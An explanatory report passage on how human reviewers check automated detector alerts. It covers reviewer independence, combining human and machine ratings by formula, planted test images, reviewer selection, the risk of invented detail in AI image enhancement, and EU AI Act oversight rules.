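The second reviewer also needs to work without knowing the first one's answer. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, people followed a human's verdict as readily as a computer's. A second reviewer who receives only pictures that the first has confirmed can easily infer the first one's answer.

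Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested whether averaging people's separate judgments improves accuracy. They used existing ratings from 73 people, from students to professional forensic face examiners, who had each rated 84 pairs of face photographs on a five-point scale. When two people were about equally accurate, their average was usually more accurate than the better of the two. The average could be much less accurate than the better person's own ratings if the gap between them was large. Random pairs did far worse than pairs chosen to suit each other, so an operator would have to test its reviewers before pairing them.

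### Evidence from outside the picture

New evidence can correct mistakes that reviewers would make from the original image, however many of them checked it. In the earlier example, a reviewer had a 28% chance of identifying a pistol that covered 4.5 cycles, assuming a pistol is as hard to tell from a phone as one tank is from another. A camera with the same lens at half the distance would show nine cycles, which raises the chance to 82% under the same formula.

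Earlier frames can help even with only one camera. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) gives an example in which viewers recognize a blue patch as a person only because they saw that person disappear behind a bush. The US Army's comparison of still images with video remains the best measurement of the gain, although it did not involve checking alerts.

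Someone at the scene can see the object itself, as Roseville's police do when they read a plate at the roadside, or may know something that no camera shows. A call to the Florida school's office, for example, might have revealed that it was a dress-up day. Asking a reviewer "What is the person holding?" is better than asking "Can you confirm the gun?", which suggests the answer.

The main drawback of looking for more evidence is the delay. Another camera may not cover the right corridor, and approaching a possible gunman is dangerous. An operator can reduce the delay by sending the police at once and continuing to look while they travel, as long as any correction reaches them.

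### Letting reviewers say they cannot tell

A reviewer who has to answer yes or no will sometimes guess, and the guess then looks like any other answer. Hua and colleagues' participants rated their confidence before they saw the computer's verdict, which makes it possible to estimate what a third answer would achieve:

| First answers kept | Share of all answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 65% |
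| All except guesses | 74% | 68% |
| Only "definitely" | 34% | 74% |

Excluding guesses improved accuracy a little, but people were still wrong on about a quarter of the pairs they felt sure about. So a "cannot tell" button only helps reviewers flag cases where they realize they are unsure.

Experts may notice more mistakes. In a 2015 experiment by Norell and colleagues, forensic experts and untrained people compared faces in pictures of varying quality. Only the experts drew more cautious conclusions from the poorer pictures.

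Software can enforce a minimum image quality, however sure reviewers feel, by measuring the size, brightness and sharpness of the marked object and withholding the "confirm" button when the picture is too poor. To set the limit, the operator could show reviewers known objects at many levels of quality and find the level at which they confirm phones as guns almost as often as they confirm real guns. Finding a person and identifying a pistol would need separate limits.

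In the earlier example of day and night alerts, withholding confirmation at night would raise the share of confirmed alerts that are true from 31% to 67%, but it would leave half the real guns unconfirmed. Discarding the night alerts would mean missing all of those guns. The alerts could instead go to the police as unverified, or to someone who can check another camera.

### Planting pictures with known answers

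Airports insert stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images that screeners inspect, a method called threat image projection. The screener responds as usual, and the computer then shows that the threat was artificial. A company that reviews alerts could similarly mix images of known guns and known false alarms into its real alerts, but it would have to stop any planted alert before it reached the police.

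Known false alarms are more useful here than known guns because they measure the false-confirmation rate directly. If a reviewer confirms 20 of 100 planted false alarms, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. A reviewer who confirms none of 30 could still have a rate of up to about 10%. At five planted false alarms a week, reaching 100 would take 20 weeks, so the method can identify a very poor reviewer fairly soon but cannot rank similar reviewers.

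The planted pictures have to be as hard to judge as real alerts. Every reviewer would do well on clear photographs of staplers. Staff could walk past the cameras at night with phones, tools and umbrellas, and the operator could keep the pictures that set off the detector. The planted set should also contain about the same share of guns as the real alerts. If guns became more common, reviewers would probably confirm more alerts of every kind.

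Planted alerts don't measure how often the detector misses guns, so the operator would still need to run staged walks or check unflagged frames.

### How people judge a train's detector

Asking reviewers how good a detector is can't replace counting its errors. In three experiments, Müller asked groups of 33 people to rate software that was supposed to find everyone near a railway track. Each group saw 48 sequences of ten pictures, with the original beside a copy in which red patches covered the people that the software had found. Müller had placed the patches by hand. The ratings ran from 0 to 100:

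| What the software did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Found everyone | 95 |
| Marked an object as a person | 79 |
| Missed someone who was harder to see | 66 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 54 |

The first, third and fourth ratings come from the first experiment. The second rating comes from the next experiment, where the ratings for finding everyone and for the harder misses were almost the same.

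A missed person's position affected the ratings more than anything else. For people who were harder to see, the average rating was 36 if they were on the track close to the train, and 82 if they were far away and off the track. Müller had told the participants that the software only had to find people and could not assess danger, but the participants seem to have rated how well it would prevent a collision.

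Participants also rated the software higher if it missed someone in only two of the ten pictures, but they rated it about as low for missing a person in three pictures as for missing them in all ten. They rated a whole sequence lower than the average of their ratings for its individual pictures. An operator who asks reviewers for a general impression may therefore get a harsher answer than one who asks about each picture.

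The most worrying result is that some participants praised the software for marking people who were still too small for them to see. This praise was justified in the first experiment, which had no false alarms. In the second, the software sometimes marked a safety vest or a poster, yet ratings for finding everyone stayed at 95. People are not verifying a detection if they trust a red patch on a few dark pixels because the software might detect what they cannot see.

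These participants were mostly young people who didn't work in the rail industry, and they judged the software instead of checking individual alerts. Professional reviewers might be stricter. But the experiments suggest that someone who expects software to detect things people can't see may not reject an alert just because the picture shows nothing recognisable.

### Combining ratings by formula

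A formula can combine a reviewer's judgement with the detector's score, so the two don't have to agree. The formula needs confidence ratings, or at least a score from the detector. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that if two judges each give only a label, no vote between them can be more accurate than the better judge.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, describe a simple version:

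p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

Here p is the chance that the answer is yes. The human's confidence is x₁ and the machine's is x₂, each positive for yes and negative for no. The weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from past cases with known answers. The researchers tested the formula on 171 neuroscience experts and three language models, all of whom had to tell real summaries of studies from altered ones. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved all seven possible teams of models.

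Phillips and colleagues took a plain average of a machine's and a person's ratings of whether two images showed the same person. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing one person gets a higher "same person" rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two. The machine scored 0.947 alone. Averaging its ratings with each of the 73 people's gave a mean score of 0.962, but 18 of the combinations did worse than the machine alone. The mean rose to 0.969 when the researchers used only the machine's ratings, rather than the average, for people who scored more than 0.092 below the machine.

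In a second test, with 184 people and 20 difficult pairs, averaging the machine's ratings with everyone's gave a mean of 0.944, below the machine's own 0.958. Leaving out the weakest performers raised the mean to 0.975. Both improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs from the same answers they used to measure them.

A little algebra shows why weak partners do harm. If two judges' ratings vary equally and their errors have a correlation of ρ, a plain average beats the better judge only when:

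weaker d′ / better d′ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the weaker judge needs at least 41% of the better one's sensitivity. This minimum rises to 63% if their errors have a correlation of 0.33, the typical figure for a person and a network in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The cutoffs that Phillips and colleagues found, converted to d′, are about 65% in the first test and 43% in the second, so they fit this explanation fairly well.

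For gun alerts, the formula would let an operator report a probability instead of the word "confirmed". Suppose past records show that 30% of high-scoring alerts are real, compared with 5% of low-scoring ones, and that a reviewer's "probably a gun" triples the odds that an alert is real. After that answer, the probability of a real gun would be 56% for a high-scoring alert and 14% for a low-scoring one.

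The main obstacle is getting the records. Kerrigan and colleagues needed as few as ten pictures with known answers to fit their method, and they also devised a version that works without any. But the method assumes that errors are unrelated, and this seemed less true as noise increased. Weights learned from daytime pictures could therefore lead to far too much confidence at night.

### Choosing and training reviewers

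People differ so much in skill that choosing reviewers well may help more than changing how they work. The second test that Phillips and colleagues used comes from a 2018 study of face matching, which reported these median scores on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Group | People | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers, who make quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
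| Super-recognisers, people with an unusual gift for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Individual scores varied widely within each group, and some untrained people did better than some examiners. Testing each person is therefore more reliable than going by job title. Hua and colleagues also say that people who compare faces for a living are sometimes no better at it than novices.

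The table doesn't show how much of the examiners' advantage comes from training, because people with a talent for faces may be more likely to take up the work. Examiners usually learn over months or years with an experienced colleague. Towler and colleagues tested short professional courses in 2019 and found little improvement. A one-day course for gun reviewers might help just as little, unless it used many difficult pictures and told people the right answer each time.

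Attitudes to automation matter too, but the findings of two studies seem to conflict. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a computer's help improved face matching more for people who had greater trust in automation. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more of its errors when they checked figures taken from company reports.

The likely reason is that the studies differed in how often the computer was right. In the face experiments it was usually right, so following it helped. In the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, four of the AI's answers were wrong, so people did better to doubt them. Reviewers of a detector that produces mostly false alarms are in a situation more like the second, so an operator might reasonably prefer sceptical reviewers, as long as it also checks how many real guns they reject.

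Beck and colleagues also tested two ways to make the 2,784 people in their study more accurate: a bonus for the most accurate tenth, and three wrong answers from the AI at the start, which might have made people more careful. Neither made a clear difference. However, people let more errors through when they had to enter the right answer each time they rejected one. An alert system that asks for a written reason only when someone rejects an alert could have the same effect, so confirming and rejecting should take equal work.

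### What sharpening and AI enhancement can recover

Brightening a picture or averaging several frames can make recorded detail easier to see. Software can also recover detail that no single frame shows by combining frames in which the object falls on slightly different parts of the sensor. In each case the detail comes from light that reached the camera.

If a picture is the only record of an object, processing it can't produce more information about the object than the picture already contains. In information theory, this rule is called the data processing inequality. AI software that sharpens a single frame fills the gaps with details that are likely, based on its training pictures.

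If blur made a gun and a phone look identical, and nine in ten similar shapes in the training pictures were guns, sharpening software would draw a sharp gun every time, even when the object was a phone. A reviewer who saw a clear trigger guard would have no sign that the software had added it, and would become more confident without any new evidence.

A research program called PULSE demonstrated in 2020 that many different faces can look the same when shrunk to 16 pixels wide. It took a face of that size and searched for a realistic, detailed face that would match it when shrunk. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face that matched the pixels.

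A Washington State court dealt with the same problem in March 2024, in *State v. Puloka*. The defendant, accused of killing three people, claimed self-defence and wanted the jury to see a ten-second phone video that a video producer had enhanced with commercial AI software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the camera had recorded. The producer did not know what videos the software's models were trained on.

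The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the technique as reliable. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but by a fixed calculation that an expert can repeat and explain. The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. It did not establish which details in the enhanced video were false, and it left the original video available as evidence.

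Invented detail can harm people before a case reaches court. In January 2026, after a masked immigration officer shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, people online used AI to "remove" the mask from a video still. The software produced a plausible face that was not the officer's, and internet users accused men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

A reviewer can still use an AI-enhanced image as a hint about where to look, with the original beside it. If a trigger guard appears only in the enhanced version, it should not count as a reason to confirm the detection. The same applies when software enhances pictures automatically before anyone sees them, as many cameras and phones now do.

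### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some of these safeguards but does not set a standard for how well they must work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since Fysh and Bindemann's students could not fully ignore a computer's labels even when told to.

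The European Commission's *Article 14* page also gives a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer, or whether both may rely on the same poor image. It doesn't apply to detectors that find guns or vehicles without identifying anyone.

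According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police are among the main users of live facial recognition, so this exception could greatly weaken the rule.

These duties do not apply yet because the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

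Article 14 does not specify how many errors a reviewer may make. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can check that two trained people confirmed a match, but would need an experiment to find out how many false matches they would have accepted.

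Aviation security comes closer to a tested standard because European rules require airport X-ray screeners to take regular image-recognition tests. A similar rule for people who review automated alerts would have to set a maximum false-confirmation rate and specify how poor the test images must be, since a reviewer could easily pass a test on daylight images and still confirm 40% of the false alarms at night.
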